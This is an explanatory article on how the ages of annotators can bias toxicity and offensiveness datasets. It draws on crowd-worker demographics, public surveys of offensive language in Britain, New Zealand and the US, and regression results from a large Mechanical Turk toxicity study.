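# Annotator Age as a Source of Bias in Toxicity and Offensiveness Datasets

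## How offence labels are made, and the ages of the people who make them

Toxicity and offensiveness datasets are collections of online comments that people have marked as abusive or acceptable. Researchers and companies use them to train classifiers, which are programs that score new comments. A website can use the score to decide whether to hide a comment, send it to a human moderator or ask the writer to reconsider. The people who mark the comments are called annotators or raters, and everyone who marked a given dataset makes up its rater pool. Age becomes a source of bias when older and younger annotators judge the same comments differently and the pool contains far more of one group than the other.

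"Toxicity" and "offensiveness" overlap in meaning but are not synonyms, and the field uses many other labels. In *The Unseen Targets of Hate*, Yu, Sen and colleagues (2024) found 492 datasets in papers published up to March 2022, built to detect hate speech, cyberbullying, offensiveness, abuse or toxicity. Here, an age difference means any gap between the ratings of older and younger annotators, whatever its cause. A cohort effect is a gap that comes from when people were born and would persist as they grew older. Researchers cannot tell a cohort effect from an effect of growing older using only ratings collected in a single year.

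### From a comment to a score

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) gathered more than 100,000 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan. Each comment is an item in the dataset. In one, a Twitter user told another that a third person had at least served, while the recipient was "a weirdo making memes online all day like a little lunatic". This is plainly an insult, though a mild one by the standards of 4chan, and people can reasonably differ over whether it is toxic.

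The first step is choosing which comments to label. A random sample wastes most of the annotators' time, because most comments are harmless. *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) drew comments at random from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and annotators found personal attacks in only 0.9% of them. The dataset, now known as Wikipedia Detox, therefore also includes comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, written around the time of the block. Annotators found attacks in 16.9% of these. Kumar and colleagues instead scored candidate comments with the Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that returns a number between 0 and 1. In a pilot, raters mostly agreed about comments with very low or very high scores and disagreed about those in the upper middle, so half of the final dataset consists of comments that scored between 0.5 and 0.8.

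Annotators' age can matter even in the choice of comments, before the new annotators read any. Perspective learned from earlier annotators, so their sense of what is toxic influenced which comments the later ones saw. Many researchers search by keyword instead, and *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) counted 73 such datasets among 135. A keyword list finds only the insults its compilers already know, and slang dates quickly. Pei and Jurgens (2023) also favoured borderline comments when they built the POPQUORN dataset for *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, guessing that an annotator's background matters most for these. If they were right, datasets built this way will show larger age differences than a platform would find in its ordinary traffic.

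Dataset builders also have to choose the wording of the question. Kumar and colleagues asked people what they look for when deciding whether a post is "hateful", "offensive" or "toxic", and got 225 usable answers. People read "hateful" narrowly, as insults and attacks on identity. "Toxic" was the broadest term, including threats and comments that contribute nothing to the discussion, and the researchers used it in their survey. Wulczyn and colleagues asked whether a comment contained a personal attack or harassment, after trying several phrasings and keeping the one on which annotators agreed most. Choosing a question this way is sensible if disagreement is noise, but if part of the disagreement follows age, it will hide some of that part.

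Instructions can narrow the differences further. Wang and colleagues borrow a distinction between prescriptive guidelines, which tell annotators what to count, and descriptive ones, which ask for their own view. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) used both. Half of its annotators saw a definition of extremely offensive language, and the other half relied on their own. Generational differences in taste can affect the labels more under descriptive guidelines.

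Age most obviously affects labels through recruitment, since people who never visit a labelling platform cannot contribute. Kumar and colleagues recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They accepted US residents over 18 with an approval rating of at least 95% and paid $1 for a survey that took a median of 13 minutes. Quality checks then remove some recruits. Wulczyn and colleagues set a ten-question test and dropped anyone who scored below 70%, about 2% of contributors. Filtering responses can also affect age groups unevenly. In D3CODE, annotators could answer that they did not understand a comment, and Davani and colleagues left those answers out of their later analyses. People aged 50 or over gave that answer about 5% of the time, against about 4% for younger people, so the exclusion removed a slightly larger share of older annotators' responses.

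Several people rate each item. Wulczyn and colleagues collected at least ten judgements per comment; Kumar and colleagues settled on five, after a pilot in which five ratings brought 78% of comments within 10% of the average from ten raters. For the comment about memes, two annotators chose "very toxic", one "moderately toxic", one "slightly toxic" and one "not at all toxic". Such splits are normal, and all five raters gave the same rating to only 15% of the comments. Researchers often report inter-rater reliability, which is agreement beyond what chance would produce. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. Wulczyn and colleagues obtained 0.45, and Pei and Jurgens 0.29 for offensiveness. More ratings per item make the average steadier but don't correct for an unrepresentative pool of raters, because the average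 still reflects the views of whoever is in the pool.

The ratings are usually combined into one label. Kumar and colleagues took the median, which makes the comment about memes "moderately toxic". If a platform treats "moderately toxic" and above as toxic, three of the five annotators are on the toxic side, and the label would have flipped if the middle annotator had been slightly more tolerant. The cut-off matters too. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (April 2026) counts everything above "not at all toxic" as toxic, which makes the vote four to one. That paper still trains on these 2021 ratings, which illustrates how a pool's ages can matter for years. Wang and colleagues found that 48 of their 135 datasets used a simple majority rule and nine discarded the items on which annotators disagreed. Both practices erase a minority's view, whether or not the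 minority is an age group. Only disaggregated data, which keep every annotator's rating, allow anyone to check for this afterwards.

The last step is to train a classifier by adjusting a model until its predictions come close to the labels. Wulczyn and colleagues compared training on the majority vote with training on the share of annotators who called a comment an attack, which is 0.7 if seven of ten did. They measured the mismatch between the labels y and the predictions ŷ by cross-entropy, −Σ yᵢ log ŷᵢ, where i runs over the two classes, attack and no attack. Training on shares worked better, even for predicting the majority vote. In their best model, it raised the rank correlation between the model's scores and the actual share of annotators who saw an attack from 0.59 to 0.68.

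If a model learned from the share of annotators who called each comment an attack, its score estimates that share for a new comment. If it learned from majority votes, its score estimates the probability that most annotators would call the comment an attack. Both estimates refer to people like those in the annotator pool. The website then treats comments that score above a set threshold as toxic, but the score does not show how old the annotators were.

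### How old the annotators are

Crowd workers are younger than the adult population, and much younger in the pools with published figures. The census shares in the table below come from *Evaluating Amazon Effects and the Limited Impact of COVID-19* (2025), a study of online purchases with its own sample of 5,027 US consumers. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025) provides a second Mechanical Turk pool of 837 US workers, surveyed on an unrelated subject in December 2022. D3CODE, whose 4,309 annotators come from 21 countries, uses different age bands, so its rows do not exactly match the others.

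| Group | Youngest band | Middle band | Oldest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, census | 18–34: 29% | 35–54: 32% | 55+: 38% |
| Kumar and colleagues, toxicity raters | 18–34: 52% | 35–54: 38% | 55+: 10% |
| US consumers recruited online | 18–34: 51% | 35–54: 38% | 55+: 11% |
| Mechanical Turk workers, 2022 | 18–34: 65% | 35–54: 29% | 55+: 6% |
| D3CODE, North America | 18–30: 48% | 30–50: 32% | 50+: 21% |
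| D3CODE, Western Europe | 18–30: 47% | 30–50: 31% | 50+: 22% |
| D3CODE, Oceania | 18–30: 31% | 30–50: 43% | 50+: 26% |
| D3CODE, Sinosphere | 18–30: 39% | 30–50: 42% | 50+: 19% |
| D3CODE, Indian cultural sphere | 18–30: 43% | 30–50: 36% | 50+: 21% |
| D3CODE, Arab culture | 18–30: 52% | 30–50: 33% | 50+: 15% |
| D3CODE, Latin America | 18–30: 55% | 30–50: 32% | 50+: 13% |
| D3CODE, sub-Saharan Africa | 18–30: 60% | 30–50: 30% | 50+: 10% |

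Broad age bands can hide how few annotators are very young or very old. In the pool of Kumar and colleagues, 12% were aged 18–24, 40% were 25–34 and 3% were 65 or over, with no minors. The D3CODE figures reflect a deliberate effort to recruit people aged 50 or older, who use crowdsourcing platforms less. Davani and colleagues wanted this group to make up at least 15% of annotators in each region, but fell short in Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa.

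The age data for Wikipedia Detox are less complete. Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (2020), in *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics*, had demographic details for 2,190 of the dataset's 4,053 workers, in five age bands from "under 18" to "over 60". The bands were so uneven that the researchers merged them into two, under 30 and over 30, which grouped workers in their early thirties with those over 60.

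If five raters drawn at random from the pool of Kumar and colleagues labelled each comment, about 59% of comments would have no rater aged 55 or over. If the raters were drawn at random from US adults, the figure would be about 9%, based on census age shares. People under 35 would form a majority on 54% of panels from the pool, compared with 16% of panels from US adults.

The age skew affects the labels only if age groups judge comments differently. The share of a pool that calls a comment toxic is a weighted average, p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …, where each w is an age group's share of the pool and each p is the fraction of that group who would call the comment toxic. If people over 55 were 20 percentage points more likely than everyone younger to object to the comment about memes, raising their weight from 10% to the census figure of 38% would increase the overall share by a little under six points.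 That could change the label of a borderline comment, but not of a clear one.

Researchers can pay for a more balanced sample. Pei and Jurgens used a service from the survey platform Prolific that matches participants to the US population by age, sex and race. This matching can fall short in large samples. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), an experiment with 4,927 Prolific participants, had too many people aged 25–44 and too few over 65 because the platform had trouble finding enough people from the rarer groups. Without matching, samples still skew young, as the Prolific sample did in *SCOOTER* (2025), a set of six image-rating experiments.

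Figures for the commercial labelling workforce are scarcer, and the degree of age skew varies between them. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) reports that 65% of surveyed US annotators were under 44, compared with 57% of the US workforce. The gap is modest, but the comparison leaves out retired people, who are a large part of the adult public. The labelling company Scale AI commissioned the study, as The National's *An Oxford Economics report* (2025) notes, but the company seems to have little to gain from misreporting ages. The workforce is much younger in Egypt, where Raymond, Neveux and colleagues' *Data Work in Egypt* (2025) found that 74% of surveyed platform workers were between 18 and 34. Egypt's young population must explain some of this. Content moderation is among the jobs on those platforms, but neither survey gives separate ages for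 full-time moderators employed by social media companies or their contractors.

Academic projects often recruit annotators who are easy to reach instead of crowdworkers. *ToxiREX* (2026), a toxicity dataset in six languages, used seventeen university staff and students. Twelve were taking bachelor's or master's degrees, and one of the Dutch annotators was in her sixties. A pool this small may include only one person from a given age group.

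### How often datasets describe their annotators

*ToxiREX* is unusual in publishing such details about its annotators. *Directions in Abusive Language Training Data* (Vidgen and Derczynski, 2020) reviewed 63 datasets and found no information about the annotators in 27 of them. Another 24 had very little, perhaps only whether the annotators were native speakers. Twelve had detailed information, and only four of those were in English.

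In a newer review of 135 datasets, Wang and colleagues found that 78 came with no annotator demographics and 33, or 24%, reported age in some form. The increase from 19% in the earlier review does not show progress, because that review counted only datasets with "detailed information", while the newer one counted any mention of age. Many of the datasets are also probably the same, since Wang and colleagues began from a catalogue that Vidgen and Derczynski had assembled.

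*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger audit that covers language research as a whole. It used a language model to extract 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. For 90% of the tasks, the papers stated how annotators were recruited, but for only 19% did they state whether annotators were trained. They reported annotators' demographics somewhat more often for subjective tasks such as hate speech, though still not consistently. Overall reporting improved up to 2021 and then levelled off, even though the field's main review system introduced a checklist in 2022 that asks authors about their annotation. The true reporting rates may be lower still, because the audit found papers by searching for annotation-related words. It recommends that papers on subjective tasks state annotators' ages.

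An average age can show that a pool of annotators was young, but not whether its youth changed the labels. Testing that requires data linking each annotator's age to their ratings, which few datasets provide. Most evidence on age and offence labels therefore comes from a handful of pools, several of them recruited for other purposes.

### Two meanings of "bias"

Researchers who write about annotator bias use "bias" in two senses, often without saying which they mean. The first is a systematic difference between groups. Al Kuwatly and colleagues use the word this way. They trained classifiers on labels from different groups of annotators and treated a statistically significant gap in performance as the sign of bias, which doesn't require judging which group is right.

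In the second sense, bias is a departure from a standard that somebody has to choose. Choosing one is harder for offence than for the length of a table. Wulczyn and colleagues allow that there may be no single true class, and Vidgen and Derczynski describe researchers who have moved on to asking "who should decide what the correct annotation is?" The standard might be the average judgement of a country's adults or of a site's users, the platform's written rules, or the feelings of the person the comment is aimed at.

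Annotators of every age could agree with one another and all misread a platform's rules, which would be bias in the second sense but not the first. Or suppose that 60% of people under 35 and 40% of people over 55 would call the comment about memes toxic. That difference between groups is bias in the first sense, but which group is biased in the second sense depends on the standard. Under a rule that forbids all personal attacks, "weirdo" and "lunatic" are violations, so the older group is further from the correct answer. If the standard is the average adult's judgement, the right figure is probably somewhere between 40% and 60%, and both groups miss it.

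## What population surveys and language research say about age and offence

Broadcasting regulators have surveyed the public about offensive words for decades because they have to judge what audiences will accept. Their samples match the adult population far better than most rater pools do, and include many more people over 60. This makes them useful for testing the common expectation that older people object more to swearing and to sexual or religious profanity, while younger people object more to slurs and attacks on identity. British and American polls partly support this expectation, but the most detailed figures by age, which come from New Zealand, mostly don't. Gender matters more than age there, and middle-aged men object least.

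### Swearing and slurs by age

The newest survey is *Public attitudes towards offensive language on television, radio and video-on-demand* (2026) by Ofcom, the UK's broadcasting regulator, for which the polling company Ipsos questioned 4,289 UK adults. Ofcom tested 183 words and phrases in March 2026, and at least 1,000 people rated whether each was acceptable on television before and after 9pm, the "watershed" before which British channels avoid material unsuitable for children. People treated swearing as milder than discriminatory language because swearing does not target a group. They also felt that society had become more tolerant of swearing and less tolerant of slurs. If people keep the standards they learn when young, such a trend would leave older people more offended by swearing and younger people more offended by slurs.

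*Language that may offend in broadcasting* (2025), a report from New Zealand's Broadcasting Standards Authority, allows a direct test. The research company Verian surveyed 1,501 adults online in September 2025 and weighted the answers to match the census by age, gender, region and ethnicity. The survey covered 31 words and asked, "Please rate how acceptable or unacceptable you find each of these words in broadcasting." Each word's figure includes only the people who knew it. The table gives the percentage who called a word totally or fairly unacceptable, averaged over the words in each of the survey's six categories.

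| Category (number of words) | Men 18–29 | Men 30–39 | Men 40–59 | Men 60+ | Women 18–29 | Women 30–39 | Women 40–59 | Women 60+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General profanity (5) | 60 | 48 | 43 | 53 | 61 | 60 | 59 | 71 |
| Blasphemy (1) | 68 | 57 | 50 | 69 | 69 | 69 | 70 | 81 |
| Sexist words (5) | 69 | 59 | 47 | 53 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 78 |
| Racial and ethnic slurs (11) | 65 | 57 | 57 | 62 | 75 | 75 | 79 | 80 |
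| Sexual orientation and gender identity (5) | 70 | 62 | 57 | 59 | 79 | 80 | 82 | 82 |
| Disability and mental health (4) | 57 | 45 | 43 | 48 | 64 | 62 | 68 | 75 |

Women over 60 object to general profanity about 10 points more than women under 30, and to blasphemy 12 points more, which fits the first half of the hypothesis. But among men, the youngest object to profanity more than the oldest.

Among women, the oldest object slightly more than the youngest to racial slurs and slurs about sexuality, which contradicts the claim that younger people object more to attacks on identity. The claim fits men better, since men under 30 object more than men over 60 to sexist words and to slurs about sexual orientation and gender identity. But these younger men also object more to ordinary swearing, so they seem to be stricter in general rather than especially sensitive to attacks on identity.

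A weaker version of the hypothesis, about emphasis, fits the data a little better. Older women's extra disapproval is larger for profanity and blasphemy than for racial slurs, where it is five points. But it is about as large for disability-based insults as for profanity, which the hypothesis would not predict.

The groups are small, with between 76 and 245 people rating any one word. A gap of less than about 12 points on a single word could easily be chance, and averaging over words helps less than expected because the same people rated them all. The 23-point gap between men and women aged 40–59 on racial slurs is much too large to be chance. Middle-aged men also object to profanity 17 points less than the youngest men, which is probably not chance either. The survey's summary describes older men as the most tolerant group, but across all 31 words an average of 51% of men aged 40–59 objected,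 compared with 57% of men over 60.

Comparing only the youngest and oldest groups would miss this dip and show almost no age difference. When men and women are weighted equally, 61% of the youngest group and 62% of the oldest object to the average general swear word, compared with 51% of people aged 40–59. Splitting annotators into under and over 30, as Al Kuwatly and colleagues did, would put the most tolerant group and one of the strictest in the same over-30 category.

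Some of the pattern may come from who belongs to each age group. In the New Zealand survey, 64% of Asian respondents objected to the F-word, compared with 52% of those of European descent. New Zealand's Asian and Pacific populations are younger than its European one, which could help explain why young men were strict. Older people's greater objection to blasphemy may come more from faith than from age, if they are more often Christian. The blasphemy in the survey offended 84% of Christians and 53% of people with no religion, while the two groups gave identical answers about the N-word.

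British polling on swearing fits the hypothesis much better. YouGov asked people how offensive they found 48 words, and 77% of over-65s called the F-word very or fairly offensive, against 40% of people aged 18–34. Among the older group, 43% found swearing on television after 9pm unacceptable, against 10% of the younger group. The age gap doesn't appear for every sexual word, as a vulgar term for the vagina offended 46% of both groups. These figures may understate offence a little, because 6% of respondents declined to answer questions that contained swear words.

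The gap for the F-word is 37 points in Britain but eight in New Zealand, averaging men and women. The New Zealand question is about broadcasting, which might lead young adults to think of children listening, but YouGov also found a large gap when it asked about television. YouGov's older group starts at 65 rather than 60, which would account for some of the difference. The rest may be a real difference between the countries, so it is risky to apply an age gap measured in one country to annotators in another.

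Older people's stronger objection to swearing comes largely from older women. In Britain, another YouGov poll found that 36% of people wanted tighter limits on swearing on television, compared with 68% of women over 60. Ipsos found that 44% of men and 37% of women were willing to accept swearing in conversations at work, and that the difference came from the older age groups. In New Zealand, the gap between men and women on general profanity is one percentage point among people under 30 and 18 points among those over 60.

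American surveys ask more about what to do with offensive speech. Pew Research Center's *Americans' views of offensive speech aren't necessarily clear-cut* (2024) surveyed 8,709 adults in April 2024. It found that 62% saw "people being too easily offended by things others say" as a major problem, while 47% thought the same of people saying very offensive things. In 2015, Pew Research Center had asked people to choose between letting citizens say things in public that offend minority groups and giving the government the power to stop them. The share favouring prevention fell steadily with age:

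| Generation | Age in 2015 | Government should be able to prevent such statements |
|---|---|---|
| Millennials | 18–34 | 40% |
| Generation X | 35–50 | 27% |
| Baby boomers | 51–69 | 24% |
| Silent Generation | 70–87 | 12% |

The ages come from *Poll* (Gill, 2015), a news report on the findings. The findings are the clearest support for the idea that younger people object more to attacks on identity, but the survey question was about censorship. Someone can find a slur disgusting and still not want the government to ban it, and older Americans may hold that view more often. Even among Millennials, 58% would have allowed the speech.

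### Why age groups might differ

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for age differences in offence. Surveys and focus groups can suggest which are plausible but rarely test them. One is that people keep the norms they learned when young. In Ofcom's *Attitudes to potentially offensive language and gestures on TV and radio* (2016), a study with 248 participants, many younger people found the word "coloured" unacceptable as a description of a person, while some older people did not see it as derogatory. An annotator who learned the word when it was an ordinary term may read a comment containing it as merely old-fashioned.

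Norms learned in youth can make older people more tolerant of slurs, but older people may object more when a word has changed its meaning among some young people. Ofcom's *Public attitudes towards offensive language on TV and Radio* (2021) included separate focus groups for first- and second-generation South Asians. One woman, born abroad, found a common British slur for Pakistanis deeply offensive, but her son told her that he and his friends used it as a term of endearment. A few second-generation participants also knew of this use between friends, though they thought the word highly offensive from anyone who was not Asian.

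Desensitisation is another possible explanation, since people who hear a word constantly may stop reacting to it. Several participants in the 2021 focus groups said this had happened to them. YouGov's figures are consistent with this explanation, as 47% of people aged 18–34 swear every day, compared with 19% of over-65s. But it could easily be that people swear more because swearing doesn't bother them.

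There is also some evidence that exposure can make a word more offensive. Between 2021 and 2025, the share of New Zealanders who found the C-word totally unacceptable in any broadcast rose from 57% to 66%. The Broadcasting Standards Authority suggests that heated public arguments, including in parliament, had made people more aware of the word's misogyny. This explanation is a reasonable guess. If it is right, hearing a word used casually and hearing it used as an attack may have opposite effects, so the amount of exposure alone would be a poor predictor of offence.

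Familiarity with slang also affects judgements, because people cannot recognise an insult they have never met. Older participants in Ofcom's 2016 study recognised fewer of its 150 words and gestures, and tended to miss recent slang. One woman over 75 said that many of the words meant nothing to her. This could make older annotators more lenient towards comments in current slang. However, participants also said that broadcasters should take care with unfamiliar words, since these were probably offensive to someone, and an annotator who reasons this way might mark a harmless comment as toxic. Surveys that exclude people who don't know a word, as New Zealand's did, remove the effect of unfamiliarity from their figures, but a comment dataset may retain it.

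The last mechanism is personal experience of abuse. In the 2021 focus groups, some people said that hearing a slur against their own community brought back harmful experiences, and transgender participants described avoiding programmes that made jokes about them. This would create an age difference only if one generation had suffered more abuse than another, or a different kind. Kumar and colleagues recorded harassment by age alongside toxicity ratings. But abuse also happens offline and to older people. Both first- and second-generation South Asians told Ofcom that people had used the slur for Pakistanis against them.

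People are not always offended by insults aimed at their own group. In the 2016 study, only some older participants disliked insults aimed at older people, and they disliked them only mildly. Many participants of various ages found these insults funny or harmless. An older annotator may therefore be no stricter than a younger one about comments that mock older people.

### Separating age, birth year and survey year

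If people become stricter about swearing as they age, the under-35s of 2035 will judge it much as the under-35s of 2025 do, but if people keep the norms of their youth, a new generation may judge it quite differently. Sociolinguists often infer how a language is changing by comparing younger and older speakers at one moment. This method, called apparent time, assumes that adults keep their early habits. The alternative is age grading, in which every generation changes its habits at the same stage of life.

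A single survey cannot separate the effect of age from the effect of year of birth, because people who are 40 years older were also born 40 years earlier. Suppose a 2025 survey finds that 40% of 25-year-olds and 70% of 65-year-olds object to a word. The gap is 30 points over 40 years, or 0.75 points a year. Objection could rise by 0.75 points with each year of life, or it could stay fixed for life but be 0.75 points lower for each later year of birth.

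The two explanations predict different results for a second survey in 2035, but that survey would not settle the matter, because its results could also reflect a period effect, which is a change that affects people of all ages at once. In the last row below, people become stricter by 0.75 points for each year they age, while society as a whole softens by 0.75 points a year.

| Explanation | 2025, age 25 | 2025, age 65 | 2035, age 25 | 2035, age 35 | 2035, age 65 |
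|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing only | 40% | 70% | 40% | 47.5% | 70% |
| Birth year only | 40% | 70% | 32.5% | 40% | 62.5% |
| Ageing and a softening society | 40% | 70% | 32.5% | 40% | 62.5% |

The last two rows are identical, and would stay identical however many surveys followed. Let a, p and c be the yearly effects of age, survey year and birth year. Adding any number k to a and c while subtracting it from p leaves every prediction unchanged, because age plus birth year always equals survey year. Researchers can separate the three straight-line trends only by assuming something from outside the data, for example that people's standards don't change after 30.

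Repeated surveys can still rule explanations out, especially when opinion moves quickly. New Zealand has asked whether words are acceptable when an interviewee on radio or television uses them, in four surveys with separate samples:

| Unacceptable from an interviewee | 2013 | 2018 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The F-word | 68% | 64% | 61% | 60% |
| A blasphemous use of "Jesus Christ" with the F-word | 79% | 73% | 67% | 70% |
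| The N-word | 77% | 79% | 81% | 85% |
| A common slur for gay men | 65% | 70% | 73% | 77% |

Between 2013 and 2025, the national share of adults who objected to the slur for gay men rose by 12 points. Deaths and eighteenth birthdays replace roughly a fifth of an adult population over twelve years. In 2025, people under 30 objected only about three points more than people over 60 did, so replacing a fifth of adults, old with young, would raise the national share by less than one point. The gap between generations may have been wider in 2013, but it would have to have been about 60 points for replacement to explain the whole rise. Immigration could account for a little more of it. Most of the rise must have come from adults who became less tolerant of the word, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that norms stay fixed after youth.

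A trend towards tolerance can also reverse. Scoop's *Audiences Less Tolerant Of Racial Or Cultural Slurs, More Relaxed Over F-word* described softening attitudes to blasphemy when New Zealand published its previous survey. In late 2025, the Broadcasting Standards Authority's *Public views on offensive language harden, racial slurs least accepted* reported that people had become less tolerant over four years, partly reversing the long decline in offence. The share who found the blasphemy totally unacceptable in every kind of broadcast rose from 46% to 53%. About 6% of adults are replaced in four years, so replacement alone could not have caused this seven-point rise, even if every new adult objected and none of those they replaced had.

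American opinion on offence also shifted between 2021 and 2024. In July 2021, Pew Research Center found that 65% of Americans said people being too easily offended was a major problem, and 53% said the same of people saying offensive things. Both figures were lower in 2024. In the 2021 survey, 37% said both were major problems, so the two views are not opposite ends of one scale.

Survey results can be compared over time only if the questions stay the same. In New Zealand, the figures for words used by a news presenter rose by at least 18 points between 2018 and 2021 for every word that both surveys covered. The figure for the F-word rose from 39% to 70% for presenters but fell slightly for interviewees. A change in how the survey described the scenario probably explains the jump better than a sudden rise in objections to presenters swearing. Toxicity datasets from different years have the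 same problem, because a change in instructions can look like a change in public opinion.

### From a word on a list to a comment

Annotators rarely judge isolated words, but in Ofcom's 2021 study 368 people rated 186 words, about 37 a day, without seeing them in a sentence. Some complained that this was difficult. Focus groups helped explain the difficulty, since participants thought a swear word was worse when aimed at a person than when used for emphasis, and they wanted to know who was speaking and why. Younger participants were among those most likely to object when a hypothetical football pundit said that a team had been "raped". They disliked the word's use as a joke about losing, though it would be unremarkable in a report of a crime.

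The setting can matter more than the rater's age. In New Zealand, 44% of respondents found the F-word unacceptable in stand-up comedy after 8.30pm, but 74% did when a breakfast radio host used it. That is a 30-point difference, compared with eight points between the youngest and oldest adults. The setting made less difference for the N-word, which 78% found unacceptable in the comedy and 89% on the radio. An age gap in ratings of swearing may therefore depend on whether annotators imagine a comment on a children's video or in an argument between friends.

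Questions about broadcasting also make people think about an audience. Participants in the 2016 study usually began by considering whether a word might hurt others, particularly children and minorities, rather than whether it offended them personally. An annotator judging whether a comment is toxic may take either approach. Older people could therefore be more offended themselves yet give the same rating as younger people who are protective of others.

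The comment about memes from Kumar and colleagues' dataset shows that a toxicity rating may depend little on how offensive the individual words are. Ofcom's 2021 study classed "looney", which is similar to the comment's "lunatic", as mild and unlikely to concern most audiences. The insult comes mostly from the comparison with someone who had served and from the sneer at making memes, so a rater's opinion of individual words would not determine the label. Word surveys are a better guide to comments that offend mainly through a slur or swear word. Researchers can check this in annotation data by testing whether the effect of age changes when a comment contains hateful words.

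## Large rating surveys that recorded annotators' ages

Rating whole comments is closer to moderation labelling than rating single words is. Three large studies collected such ratings from people of known age, and their results differ on which age group is stricter. In the largest, adults under 35 called slightly more comments toxic than older adults did. In a study of jokes, older people took more offence. In the third, which used comments that Reddit moderators had removed, which group is stricter depends on how the votes are counted.

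### Toxicity ratings from 17,280 crowd workers

The largest study is the Mechanical Turk survey by Kumar and colleagues. Researchers still reuse its ratings, for example in *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026). The survey had 17,280 participants and 107,620 comments, of which 67% came from Twitter, 18% from 4chan and 15% from Reddit. Participants rated comments in batches of 20, and five people rated each batch. That makes about 538,000 ratings, or 31 per person, so some people must have taken the survey more than once. The researchers deliberately included many borderline comments, so the sample is not typical of the three sites. The question was "How toxic do you personally find this comment?", so ratings could vary a lot with personal taste.

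To compare groups, the researchers treated an answer of "moderately toxic" or higher as flagging the comment. They then fitted a regression that predicts π, a person's chance of flagging a random comment, from that person's traits:

log(π / (1 − π)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each x is 1 if the person has a given trait and 0 if not. The fraction π / (1 − π) is the odds of flagging, so a 30% chance means odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. Raising e to the power β gives the trait's odds ratio, which is the odds for someone with the trait divided by the odds for an otherwise similar person without it. The last column below converts the odds ratios into probabilities, assuming the comparison group flags 30% of comments.

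| Trait | Comparison group | Odds ratio | Share flagged, if comparison group flags 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.238 | 34.7% |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.227 | 34.5% |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 0.972 | 29.4% |
| Aged 55–64 | Aged 35–44 | 0.980 | 29.6% |
| Aged 65+ | Aged 35–44 | 0.977 | 29.5% |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.330 | 36.3% |
| Has been a target of similar comments | Has not | 1.483 | 38.9% |
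| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.644 | 41.3% |
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.840 | 44.1% |

An odds ratio of 1.23 would raise a flagging rate of 30% to 34.5%, which is 15% more flags, not 23%. The difference between age groups is real but modest, and smaller than those associated with religion, LGBTQ+ identity and having been a target. Flagging drops at around 35 and then stays level, with no significant difference between the older age bands. The 95% interval for people aged 65 or over runs from about 0.90 to 1.06, which rules out a large gap in either direction among people like those in the survey.

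A modest difference between age groups can grow when researchers combine individual votes. If 30% of people aged 35–44 would flag a comment, a majority of a five-person panel of that age would flag it 16% of the time, compared with 23% for a panel of people under 35.

Participants who found a comment at least slightly toxic also chose reasons from a list. The table gives the odds ratios for choosing each reason, again compared with people aged 35–44.

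| Reason | 18–24 | 25–34 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 1.155 | 1.145 | 0.950 |
| Identity attack | 1.084 | 1.077 | 1.180 |
| Threat | 1.169 | 1.202 | 0.845 |
| Profanity | 1.191 | 1.144 | 0.909 |
| Sexual harassment | 1.160 | 1.152 | 1.064 |

Younger participants chose every reason more often, much as the young men in New Zealand objected more to most kinds of word. People over 65 were more likely than 35–44-year-olds to see an identity attack in a comment they found toxic and, if anything, less likely to object to profanity, which is the reverse of what people commonly expect. The identity attack result is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001), but the profanity result (p = 0.03) could easily be, given how many comparisons the researchers made.

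### What the regression holds constant

The odds ratios for age compare people who are alike in every other recorded trait, but real age groups differ in those traits. People in their early forties are more often parents than people in their early twenties, and parents flag more. Combining the odds ratios gives a childless 22-year-old about 7% lower odds of flagging a comment than an otherwise similar 40-year-old parent (1.238 / 1.330 = 0.93). Religion probably also narrows the age gap, if older participants are more religious, while LGBTQ+ identity probably widens it, since younger Americans more often identify as LGBTQ+.

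When a platform recruits young annotators, their other traits can also affect its labels, so the unadjusted age difference matters more for those labels than the adjusted one. Kumar and colleagues report only the adjusted difference. The unadjusted difference could be smaller than 1.23, or even in the opposite direction.

The regression also controls for experience of online harassment, which may hide part of the effect of age. Between 27% and 30% of participants aged 18–34 had been harassed online, compared with 20–24% of older participants. If being harassed makes people stricter, this gap is one reason younger participants are stricter. The hidden part of the effect seems small, though, because even a ten-point gap in harassment rates would raise the odds ratio for the youngest group only from 1.24 to about 1.29.

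The ratings may also have influenced the answers about harassment, which would make the odds ratio of 1.483 too high. The harassment question came after the rating task and asked whether people had been the target of comments "similar to the ones you reviewed". Someone who had just judged many of the comments toxic might remember such an experience more readily.

The regression has no annotator random intercept, a term that gives each person their own baseline of strictness. Without it, a few unusually strict young people can look like a generational difference, and *Who and What?* (2026) shows with another dataset that including it can change the conclusions. Kumar and colleagues did use a method that widens the margins of error when people vary more than chance would predict. Each of the younger bands also has thousands of participants, so a few strict people are unlikely to explain the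 gap.

Age is a weak predictor of how any one person will rate. If a pool is split in half by age, and one half flags 34.5% of comments and the other 30%, age accounts for about 0.2% of the variance in their decisions. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, found that all the recorded traits, attitudes and experiences together explained 10.6% of the variance in these ratings, the largest share among the ten annotation datasets they examined. Differences between the comments explained another 24%, which leaves about two-thirds unexplained.

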